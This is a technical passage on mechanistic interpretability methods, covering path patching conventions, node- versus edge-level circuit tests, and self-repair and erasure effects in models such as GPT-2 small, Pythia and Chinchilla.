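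Because step 3 recomputes the MLPs, they respond to the sender's new output. A "direct" effect on the logits therefore includes the route along the residual stream and every route through one or more later MLPs. Wang and colleagues chose to recompute the MLPs because they saw IOI as a matter of moving information between tokens, which only attention can do. Their ablations partly support this choice. Performance stayed good when they ablated any single MLP except the first, but ablating all the MLPs after the first destroyed it. The later MLPs therefore matter collectively, and a circuit made only of heads doesn't capture what they do.

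Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and found the same kinds of heads. They describe path patching in general as freezing all downstream components except the receivers, which would mean freezing the MLPs too. But they say that in practice they recomputed the MLPs, as Wang and colleagues did. Following only the general description would therefore measure a narrower effect.

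### MLPs as separate nodes

Freezing MLPs matters more in tasks where they do most of the computation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like the earlier one about a war that began in 1732. Their metric is the total probability of two-digit endings greater than the start year's, minus the total probability of the rest. The unmodified model scored 81.7%. For the counterfactual prompt, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes almost any ending valid.

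The graph has a node for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Patching the path from MLP 10 to the logits changes MLP 10's contribution to the final sum but leaves the input to layer 11 as it was, so the outputs of layer 11's attention and MLP don't change. Including the effect through MLP 11 requires patching a second path, from MLP 10 through MLP 11 to the logits.

MLPs 8 to 11 turned out to be the main direct contributors, along with head 9.1. Hanna and colleagues then separated each MLP's direct route from its routes through later MLPs in the circuit:

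| Patched component | Drop through the direct path | Drop through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 has no later MLP to act through. Projecting the MLP outputs through the unembedding gives results that fit this division. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above the start year, while MLP 8 mostly marks the start year, which gives later MLPs information they can use.

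In a test of the whole circuit, only the circuit's paths received the real prompt, and everything else received the 01 prompt. The model still scored 72.7%, about 89% of its original score. When the prompts were swapped and the circuit received the 01 prompt, the score fell to −36.6%.

### The same influence under both conventions

In the greater-than circuit, attention heads bring the start year to the last position and MLPs turn it into a preference for later years. Suppose one such head, H, adds 0.2 to the score by itself, and a single later MLP reads H's output and adds 1.5. The MLP adds nothing without H, and the final scale is fixed. Patching then gives these drops:

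| Path | MLPs recomputed (Wang and colleagues) | MLPs as nodes (Hanna and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| H → logits | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| H → MLP → logits | included above | 1.5 |
| MLP → logits | not measured | 1.5 |

Under both conventions, H is responsible for 1.7 in total. With MLPs recomputed, H looks like a strong direct contributor and the MLP doesn't appear, whereas with MLPs as nodes, H mainly supplies information to the MLP. The 1.5 then appears twice, once on a path starting at H and once on a path starting at the MLP, so the drops for overlapping paths can't be added up.

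The same thing happens in the middle of the network. If H changes an MLP's output, and that changes the query of a later head K, Wang and colleagues would count this as a direct connection from H to K, while Hanna and colleagues would count two connections, one from H to the MLP and one from the MLP to K.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of how language models come to refuse harmful requests, suggests that later MLPs can carry much of a head's influence. The experiment patched early attention outputs, with and without restoring later MLP outputs to their clean values. Restoring the MLPs removed between 26.5% and 82.8% of the effect, depending on the configuration. Restoring later attention outputs had a less regular result and sometimes made the effect larger. The MLP figures are not exactly the share that the two conventions would classify differently, since some of the influence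 may have reached the MLPs through later heads, which Wang and colleagues would freeze.

### Testing a whole set of paths

Wang and colleagues mostly patched one path at a time and looked for a change in the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to test a claim about many paths together. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter, runs all the others on a counterfactual prompt, and checks whether the output stays the same.

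They illustrate this with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, with residual connections. Written out in full, its output is

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path. To test whether $f_1$ ignores what $f_0$ writes, the researcher changes only the first occurrence from the reference prompt $x_r$ to the counterfactual prompt $x_c$:

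$$f_1\big(f_0(x_c) + x_r\big) + f_0(x_r) + x_r$$

Here $f_0$ has one value as an input to $f_1$ and another in the final sum, as $Z$ does in Pearl's example. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues implement this by giving each node its own copy of everything upstream of it, which they call treeifying the graph.

To score a hypothesis, path patching compares the average difference between the patched and original outputs with the average difference when no listed path gets the reference prompt. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and a bad one can score below zero.

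The main test by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concerned induction heads in a small two-layer attention-only model. In text with the pattern A B ... A, an induction head predicts B. In the simplest account, a head in the first layer marks B as preceded by A, and the induction head at the second A attends to the marked B and copies it. When they restricted one input of the induction heads to the paths in this account, the account explained 64.1% for the values, 48.7% for the queries and 53.3% for the keys. When they restricted all three at once, it explained only 28.2%.

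They then added paths in three rounds. Letting first-layer heads pass on information about the token at their own position raised the score to 48.6%. Allowing matches on up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. They also noticed that one of the heads copies words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding word matches, and adding paths for this raised the score to 73.5%. The simple account identifies a real mechanism but leaves out most of what these heads contribute, which is why a numerical score is useful here.

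Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on number ranges, with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-". Keeping only the paths through heads 8.8 and 9.1, and patching the paths through all other heads, recovered 72.8% of the model's performance. Both heads are in the greater-than circuit of Hanna and colleagues. But this experiment let the MLPs' outputs change in response to the patching, so it couldn't show that the MLPs compare the numbers.

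### Mixed inputs and the receiver's scale

Patching a single connection gives the receiver an input that no prompt produces. Let $r$ be the residual stream that the receiver normally reads, $h$ the sender's output and $h'$ its replacement. The receiver now reads

$$\text{Norm}(r - h + h')$$

in which one term comes from the new prompt and the rest from the original. Because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count the normalisation as part of the receiver, they recompute the scale from this mixture. The connection therefore has two effects at the receiver. It delivers a different vector from the sender, and it rescales what the receiver gets from everyone else.

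For example, with RMSNorm, suppose the sender contributes (1, 3) and the other components contribute (3, 1). The receiver's scale is then 4. Now replace the sender's output with (3, −1), a vector of the same length. The stream becomes (6, 0), and its scale rises to 4.24. Along the first axis, the contribution of the other components falls from 0.75 to 0.71, although their outputs haven't changed. Freezing the receiver's scale would remove this side effect, and the change at the receiver's input would be exactly $(h' - h)/S$, up to the learned gains.

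Hanna and colleagues checked whether the final LayerNorm distorted their reading of individual neurons by comparing a neuron's output, read through the unembedding without normalisation, with its direct effect under path patching. For the most important neurons of MLP 10, the two differed only in magnitude. This supports the unnormalised reading for individual neurons, which barely change the LayerNorm scale, but it may not hold for an entire MLP, which can change the scale much more.

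The mixture is more extreme in tests of a whole circuit. In Hanna and colleagues' test, an MLP inside the circuit received the real start year from the circuit's heads and the year 01 from components outside it. A low score could mean that the circuit is missing an important path, or that the MLP responds oddly to the conflicting input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues limit the problem by using the same counterfactual prompt for all unimportant paths. Components that read only from unimportant paths then get an ordinary input, but those that also read from important paths still get a mixture.

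### Scores for nodes and scores for edges

The move from heads to single connections also changed what "path patching" means. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines it as replacing the activation on one edge of the model's graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated this test in an algorithm called ACDC. Starting from the output, ACDC patches each incoming edge, removes it if the metric changes by less than a threshold, and continues with the components that feed the edges it keeps. Gradient methods estimate the same edge effects with far fewer runs of the model.

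Patching a node changes the input that all later components receive from it, while patching an edge changes that input for only one of them. A circuit can therefore be scored at the node level or the edge level. A node-level test ablates every component outside the circuit but keeps all connections among the components inside. An edge-level test also cuts any of those connections that the circuit doesn't include.

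Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the two for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which gave the 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's logit difference was larger than the full model's. The additional edges that this test cuts probably lower the logit difference on balance when they are intact. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when edges were ablated at every token position than only at the specified ones. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the average can be near 100% even if the circuit does much better or worse than the model on many of them.

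In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) later found a large gap in the opposite direction. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the task of continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Keeping all outgoing edges of the circuit's components, instead of only the edges ACDC had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Since the gap can go either way, there is no standard correction for converting a node score into an edge score. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level the researcher specified, which would mean edge ablation for the IOI circuit.

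The choice also affects comparisons between circuits. Merullo and colleagues found that 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same for IOI and a task about the colours of objects. Two tasks can use the same heads but connect them differently, which this count doesn't measure. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks in Gemma-3-12B overlapped substantially more in their components than in their edges.

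Circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for common and rare tokens separately and got different sets of edges. Yet the edges specific to one group also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeated extractions on the same group also varied. When several routes carry the same information, ACDC has to keep some and remove others, and small differences in the data can determine which ones it keeps. An edge's absence from such a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the components it connects don't communicate.

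### Effects that need two paths at once

Path patching is good for establishing which components influence which others, given a stated graph. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary activation patching can't distinguish. In one, component A influences the output only through B. In the other, A influences the output directly, and B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Changing A changes the output in both arrangements, but patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

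Patching one path at a time can miss effects that depend on two paths. Suppose a late MLP reads a signal directly from head H and a copy of it from an earlier MLP, and adds 1 to the logit difference if it receives at least one of them. Patching either path alone then has no effect, because the other still delivers the signal, but patching both lowers the logit difference by 1. The convention of Wang and colleagues would detect this effect because it recomputes both MLPs. It would miss the effect if the copy came from a later head, because it freezes later heads. Recomputing MLPs thus preserves the interactions among MLP routes but does not show the routes separately.

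If the late MLP needed both signals instead, patching either path, or both, would lower the logit difference by 1, so adding the two separate effects would count the drop twice. As with whole components, running both noising and denoising helps distinguish these cases.

Tests of whole sets can include such pairs, but their results can still be misleading. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that decide the output by majority vote. Any majority of them reproduces the output perfectly, so a perfect score shows that the listed paths are sufficient but not that the list is complete. Two paths that cancel each other can also appear unimportant if the researcher patches them together, even though each matters alone.

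Wang and colleagues found this problem in their own circuit. If the circuit were complete, removing a group of heads from it and from the full model should leave similar logit differences. When they searched for groups that made the results diverge, they found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model. To find out what the S-inhibition heads write, they stopped patching isolated paths, because some of the later name movers depend on earlier ones. Instead, they replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads together and recomputed everything downstream. When the replacement outputs came from prompts in which the two names had exchanged roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name now had the higher logit, by almost as much as the right name had before.

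## Ablations with later components held fixed

A researcher can measure how later components respond to the loss of a component by ablating it twice. Ablating it with everything downstream frozen gives the direct effect, and ablating it with everything downstream recomputed gives the total effect. The total effect minus the direct effect is the response of the later components, which was +1.2 for head H in the earlier example.

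### Whole layers in a 7B model

McGrath and colleagues made this comparison on a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". The outcome was the logit of the token the intact model ranked highest, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For each attention and MLP layer, they measured the direct effect at the last position with the RMSNorm scale fixed. They then resample-ablated the same layer, let the rest of the model run, and measured the total effect.

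They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, and the two measures agreed well only in the late layers.

McGrath and colleagues recorded each layer's direct contribution to the logit in the intact run and again after ablating one layer. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, the contribution of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. The researchers named the rise in a later attention layer the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

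The compensatory effect adds up these changes. If $\text{DE}(l)$ is the direct contribution of layer $l$ in the intact run and $\text{DE}^{(k)}(l)$ is its contribution after the ablation of layer $k$, then

$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l \text{ after } k} \left[\text{DE}^{(k)}(l) - \text{DE}(l)\right]$$

where the sum covers both attention layers and MLPs. If the ablated layer had added 1.0 to the logit and the compensatory effect is 0.7, the logit falls by only 0.3.

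The result depended on depth. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, since they mostly supply information to other layers. The last layers had few layers after them that could compensate. In between, the size of the direct effect predicted the size of the compensation, most closely at layer 23, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At every layer past 13, the slope of the line was below one, so compensation was incomplete on average.

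The source of the response also changed with depth. After ablations in the earlier layers, most of the response came from later attention layers. By layer 22 the MLPs' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that stopped lowering the logit. The layer with the 92% figure is therefore a poor example of one attention layer compensating for another.

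### Self-repair and erasure can give the same numbers

McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to separate these responses. In both, a component normally outputs $x = u$, where $u$ comes from the prompt, and a later component $f$ reads it. The final output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

In the erasure model, $f = -x$, so the later component always cancels the earlier one. In the self-repair model, $f = 0$ when $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. With $u = 1$, setting $x$ to zero gives the following results.

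| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Output of $f$ in the intact run | −1 | 0 |
| $y$ in the intact run | 0 | 1 |
| $y$ with $x$ removed and $f$ frozen | −1 | 0 |
| $y$ with $x$ removed and $f$ recomputed | 0 | 1 |
| Direct effect | −1 | −1 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 |
| Compensatory effect | +1 | +1 |

The three effects in the last rows are identical, but the models work differently. In the erasure model, $x$ never influences the final output, and $f$ contributes −1 to the intact run. In the self-repair model, $x$ produces the output, and $f$ contributes 0 to the intact run because it produces the output only when $x$ is missing. A researcher who reports only direct and total effects can't tell which case applies and has to look at the later components one by one.

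Wang and colleagues, who first saw backup heads in the IOI circuit, suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so it could favor models with spare components. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They suggest that training itself may occasionally break components, which would also favor robustness, but they didn't test this.

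In their experiment, attention layer 20 replaced part of layer 18's lost contribution to the logit. Layer 18 may also have supplied information that other layers use, and the direct contributions don't show whether anything replaced that information. A layer's total can also hide heads that respond in opposite directions.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda repeated the comparison with single attention heads and ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they ablated each head across 1 million tokens of the Pile, the text collection on which the model had trained. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and recorded the logit of the correct next token. Their definition is

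$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Its output on unrelated text usually adds about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

This quantity is a remainder, so it includes every response to the ablation. Self-repair measured this way therefore includes the effect of later components erasing less than they did before. It also includes the effect of a change in the final LayerNorm scale, which accounts for up to about 30% of the total on average.

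Because most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, as did many in models of several other sizes and families. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablating these heads still lowered the logit a little.

A statement such as "later layers repair 70% of the loss" is true only as an average over tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that had favoured the correct token made that token more likely. Head 20.14 had sizeable direct effects, but they had no clear relation to the change in the logit after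 ablation.

Self-repair can also be negative. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by 0.9 without it, the formula gives −0.4. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, since later components perform worse without the head's output. Repair and breakage can happen in the same run, and the formula gives only their net effect. A value of zero could mean that no later component responded, or that 0.3 of repair offset 0.3 of breakage.

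### Erasure by individual neurons

Rushing and Nanda traced some of the repair to single MLP neurons. They ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP in Pythia-160M, and looked at the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most. On each of these tokens they picked the neuron with the largest share of the repair. This neuron had usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation, which they call anti-erasure. The MLP as a whole usually raised the logit on the same tokens, so a measurement of the whole layer would have missed the erasure.

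Rushing and Nanda count opposite-signed effects as erasure only if the later component responds to the earlier one. Ablating the earlier component is one way to check this. Opposite signs alone are not enough, because a third component further upstream could cause one component to raise a logit and another to lower it, without either reading the other.

The repair was often concentrated in a few neurons. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, but when head 30.8 was ablated, the top neuron alone compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that did the repair varied with the text. For head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

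Choosing the top neurons separately for each token also makes the repair look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda suspect that roughly 40% of the neurons in the final MLP change slightly after an ablation, some up and some down. Most of these changes cancel, so the few largest positive ones can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

### Stopping the backup heads from responding

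The experiments so far measure how much later components change. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests what happens when particular components are prevented from changing. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it ablates some heads, freezes others at their outputs from the unablated run, and lets everything else recompute.

The intact model had a logit difference of 2.57 on this experiment's prompts. Zero-ablating the three name movers lowered it only to 2.29, although these heads contributed most of the difference in the intact run. The direct contributions, each calculated with the final LayerNorm scale of its own run, show how the other heads compensated.

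| Heads | Intact run | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The backup name movers roughly tripled their contribution. The total contribution of the other heads changed slightly more, from lowering the logit difference to raising it. These heads include the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, so some of the change probably comes from them suppressing that name less. Self-repair and reduced erasure seem to occur together, as in the Chinchilla model.

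The backup heads also responded gradually. When the researchers scaled the name movers' outputs down in steps of a quarter, the length of the backup heads' outputs grew at each step and ended 15% greater. The outputs of random heads stayed almost the same.

The freezing test then measures how much the logit difference depends on the response of a chosen set of heads $X$. With $m$ for the logit difference and $S$ for the name movers,

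$$L(X) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } X)$$

Freezing the eight backup heads at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57 (standard deviation 0.09 over four sets of prompts), from 2.29 to about 1.72. Freezing keeps the heads' original contribution and removes only the increase that followed the ablation, which was 1.11. The drop was about half of what simple addition would predict, probably because the rest of the network could also respond to the freezing.

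Removing the backup heads altogether has a larger effect. Ablating only the backup heads lowered the logit difference by 0.30, and ablating only the name movers lowered it by 0.28. Ablating all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from ablating each head separately.

The study's main purpose is to find such heads without knowing them in advance. Its method ablates each candidate head $u$ twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and scores how much its effect grows:

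$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u)$$

Here $z_0$ are the intact logits, the subscripts list the ablated heads, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change across the whole output distribution. The table compares the effect of freezing the method's top eight heads with the effect of freezing eight heads chosen in other ways.

| Eight frozen heads | Further loss | Known backups among them |
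|---|---|---|
| the known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| largest growth in effect | 0.90 | 4 |
| largest effect once the name movers are gone | 0.03 | 1 |
| random | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |
| highest gradient estimate in the intact model (AtP*) | 1.36 | 0 |
| outputs that vary in size with the name movers' | 1.97 | 3 |

Freezing the method's heads lowers the logit difference far more than freezing heads chosen only for their effect after the ablation. The drop is also larger than for random heads, although the random result varied a lot (standard deviation 0.37). But the two largest drops come from other selections, one of which contains no known backups. A large drop therefore shows that the heads' response supports the logit difference, but not that they are backups.

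Suppression could explain part of this. Another selection, based on the change in direct contribution, repeatedly included the negative name mover 10.7, and freezing the selected heads lowered the logit difference by 1.62. Freezing a negative name mover keeps its suppression at full strength even when the name movers no longer provide anything to suppress. This lowers the logit difference, just as preventing a real backup head from responding would.

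The researchers therefore added a test that compares whole ablations. They removed the name movers together with each selection of eight heads, and compared the resulting logit difference with the one they got by removing the name movers and the known backups. The two differed on average by 0.99 for their method, 1.24 for random heads, 1.79 for the heads that vary with the name movers, and 2.70 for the gradient selection. Their method came closest, but 0.99 is still large compared with the intact model's logit difference of 2.57, and random heads did fairly close to as well.

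The evidence that the response is specific to the name movers is stronger. With the name movers removed, the score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This fell to about 40% when the researchers instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage at similar depth. The ranking also held when they froze the LayerNorm scales.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The researchers tested twelve combinations of prompt template and removed heads, including induction and duplicate token heads, and froze each candidate head separately. The score and the freezing loss had a positive rank correlation in eleven of the twelve, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

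### Contributions and responses with opposite signs

Freezing single components can also show how a small change travels through a network. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on prompts like "Rachel is orange. Simon is purple. The color of Rachel is". In a middle layer, Shu added a small amount of a vector that represents how the two colours are related. Shu then measured the margin, which is the logit of the right colour minus that of the other colour, averaged over prompts where the two colours differ. The gain $\beta$ is the rate at which this margin changes as the edit grows.

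Shu compared two properties of each late component. Its static contribution is what it adds to the margin in the unedited run, with the normalisation held fixed, as in direct logit attribution. Its transmission is the part of the gain that disappears when the component stays at its unedited output and everything else responds:

$$\tau_k = \beta - \beta_{k \text{ frozen}}$$

For two components these had opposite signs. The gains and transmissions below are in thousandths.

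| Component | Static contribution | Gain, nothing frozen | Gain, component frozen | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MLP 28 | +0.286 | +5.19 | +10.50 | −5.31 |
| Llama, attention layer 13 | −0.308 | −7.43 | −9.80 | +2.37 |

MLP 28 contributes towards the right answer in the unedited run, but its response to the edit halves the gain. Both can be true because direct logit attribution measures a component's contribution in a given run, while transmission measures how that contribution changes with the component's input. For example, a component that outputs $3 - x$ contributes +2 when $x = 1$, but its contribution falls as $x$ rises. The sign of one measure doesn't predict the sign of the other, so attribution in the intact run is a poor guide to how a component will respond to an intervention.

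Averaging can also hide transmission. In Qwen's attention layer 23, transmission was +2.31 when the question concerned the first of the two facts and −2.27 when it concerned the second, so the overall average was only +0.02.

Shu also froze groups of layers to separate the routes. If $\beta_A$, $\beta_M$ and $\beta_{AM}$ are the gains with selected late attention layers, selected late MLPs, or both groups frozen, the gain through paths that use both groups is

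$$\beta - \beta_A - \beta_M + \beta_{AM}$$

In Llama, the paths through both the attention layers and the MLPs contributed +6.01, which offset nearly half of the −12.68 from the paths through the attention layers alone. Unlike the effects of full ablations, the contributions of all groups of paths add up exactly to the gain, because they are slopes at the same unedited run.

To test whether the final normalisation produced these results, Shu froze the final RMSNorm scale at its value for each unedited prompt. The gain went from +5.19 to +6.07 in Qwen and from −7.43 to −7.66 in Llama, and the contribution from each group of paths kept its sign. The final scale therefore changes the size of the effects but isn't the source of the opposing routes. The model still recomputed the scales inside the network, so the test doesn't rule out a role for them.

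These are very small edits on artificial prompts, so the slopes may not predict the effect of a full ablation. Random vectors of the same length passed through the selected attention layers about as strongly, so those layers are not specific to this kind of information.

### When the direct effect is too generous

If later components always erase a head's output, freezing them gives the head credit for something that never reaches the logits. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers, numbered from 0, and eight heads per layer. To track how much of a head's output $b$ is still present in the residual stream $a$, they used the projection ratio

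$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none of it remains in that direction. Across 300 text samples, the ratio for head 0.2 was about 1 after the head had written its output, and it stayed there through layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2 it was 0.12. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the output of head 0.2.

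Janiak and colleagues checked that the six heads were responding to head 0.2 by subtracting its output from the heads' value inputs only. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depended on this route. Because the erasure runs mostly through the values, freezing only the attention patterns would not stop it from responding. Freezing the outputs of the later heads does stop the response, which makes ablating head 0.2 look far more damaging than it is.

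The erasure also appeared in the logits. In 30 text samples, Janiak and colleagues took the model's top two predictions at every position and measured how much each head contributed to the difference between their logits. Head 0.2's contribution correlated at −0.70 with the part of the six heads' contribution that came from reading head 0.2's output. On average, the six heads cancelled about 61% of the contribution that direct logit attribution gives for head 0.2.

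They then looked for prompts where this would mislead a researcher. They picked four tokens that head 0.2's output happens to promote, and for each wrote a prompt that the token naturally completes. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model preferred "bottom" to "top" by 1.07, and direct logit attribution attributed a substantial part of this to head 0.2. They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times for each prompt, and its attributed contribution hardly changed. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of four other heads with high attribution. Head 0.2 therefore writes in the direction of "bottom" regardless of the text, and layer 2 removes most of that output.

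Direct logit attribution counts this constant output in full, as does zero ablation with everything else frozen. Resample ablation would have avoided the error on these prompts, because the head's output on another text favours "bottom" by about the same amount, so the measured direct effect would be near zero. It wouldn't help with a head whose output depends on the prompt but is then erased by later components, because the researcher has to let those components respond to see the erasure.

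Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, and using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution. Their example is one head in one small model. Erasure also happens in larger models, in the MLPs of Chinchilla and the neurons of Pythia, but there it is usually partial and varies with the prompt.

### When the total effect is too small

If later components are allowed to respond to an ablation, the measured effect can instead understate a head's importance, because other heads may compensate for its loss. Removing the three IOI name movers reduces performance only slightly, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses them.

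Rushing and Nanda suggest that other heads can take over after an ablation because heads in several layers can perform the same task. In their iterative inference hypothesis, the first head to perform the task also writes a signal that it is done, and later heads stay inactive unless an ablation removes that signal. To support this, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. The backups also copy names in some ordinary text, so they do more than replace ablated heads. But induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have such replacements, so the hypothesis can't apply to every head.

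Some of the response may also be an artifact of the method. An ablation can create combinations of activations that no text produces, and later components may respond to them in ways unrelated to their normal function. Freezing everything downstream prevents this, because no later component receives the altered stream. The total effect includes these abnormal responses along with real compensation.

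Rushing and Nanda partly defend ablation on the grounds that finding a circuit only requires knowing which components matter, not the exact size of each effect. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they can lose much of their measured effect and still rank near the top. McGrath and colleagues similarly argue that automated searches still get some signal as long as compensation is incomplete.

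This defence works best if compensation reduces all effects by a similar proportion. If one head has a direct effect of 1.0 and later components restore 90% of it, the first head will rank below a head with a direct effect of 0.3 and no compensation. Rushing and Nanda accept that components near the threshold can fall on the wrong side of it, and that compensation can be complete or even excessive on narrow tasks. On IOI, which is such a task, name mover 9.6 fell from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom when Vaidyanathan and colleagues switched from denoising to noising.

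Ranking heads by single ablations also often misses the backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, such a ranking placed a known backup above another head only 60% of the time, and none of the eight known backups was in the top 20. Whether that is a failure depends on what the circuit is for. The backups add little to the logit difference in the intact model, but a circuit used to predict what happens when the name movers fail needs to include them.

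## Experiments that freeze or remove only normalisation

Part of the compensation after an ablation comes from normalisation rather than from later heads or MLPs. Removing a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the next normalisation divides what remains by a smaller number, and every other component's contribution is scaled up. To isolate this effect, researchers ablate a component twice, freezing the normalisation scale in only one of the runs, or retrain a model to work without a variable scale.

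### Heads with only the final scale after them

Pythia-160M makes it possible to isolate the effect of the final LayerNorm's scale because its attention layers and MLPs run in parallel. The last MLP does not read the outputs of the last attention heads, so only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after those heads. If ablating one of them changes the logit by an amount other than the head's own contribution, the difference must come from the scale.

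Rushing and Nanda ablated head 11.2 of this model over 1 million tokens of the Pile. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, they compared the final scale before and after the ablation.

| What replaced the head's output | Tokens on which the scale fell |
|---|---|
| its output on unrelated text (resample) | 90.66% |
| its average output (mean) | 98.75% |
| zeros | 100% |

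A smaller LayerNorm scale amplifies the existing logits, which can offset a sizeable part of the drop caused by ablation. Ablating a head in the last layer can reduce the residual stream's norm by about 5%. This multiplies every logit by about 1.05, so a token with a logit of 12 gains about 0.6. Rushing and Nanda centre the logits to average zero, so that a shift common to all tokens, which wouldn't change the predictions, doesn't count as repair.

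For another head in the same layer, they plotted the change in the correct token's logit against the head's direct effect. After zero ablation, the logit sometimes rose even though the head's direct effect was to raise it. The sign reversal in the two-dimensional example therefore also occurs in a real model.

The percentages in the table probably overstate how often the scale falls in general, because Rushing and Nanda picked a head that shows the effect well and looked only at tokens that the head strongly promotes. Other components are likely to promote the same answer there, so the head's output points the same way as theirs and removing it shortens the stream more. The difference between the three replacements also varies between heads. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, zero ablation of head 11.3 changed the scale much more than the other replacements, whereas for another head all three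 changed it by similar amounts.

### What the 30% estimate measures

Heads in earlier layers have other components after them, so the scale is only one of several possible sources of repair. Rushing and Nanda calculated its share as a remainder. They took the total self-repair and subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs:

$$\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{scale}} = \text{self-repair} - \sum_{h} \Delta\text{DE}_h - \sum_{m} \Delta\text{DE}_m$$

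Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and the logit falls by only 0.4 after its ablation, so the self-repair is 0.6. If the contributions of later heads rise by 0.1 and those of later MLPs by 0.2, the remaining 0.3 comes from the change in the LayerNorm scale. All the direct effects use the original scale, so this remainder includes the rescaling of both the existing logits and whatever the later components changed.

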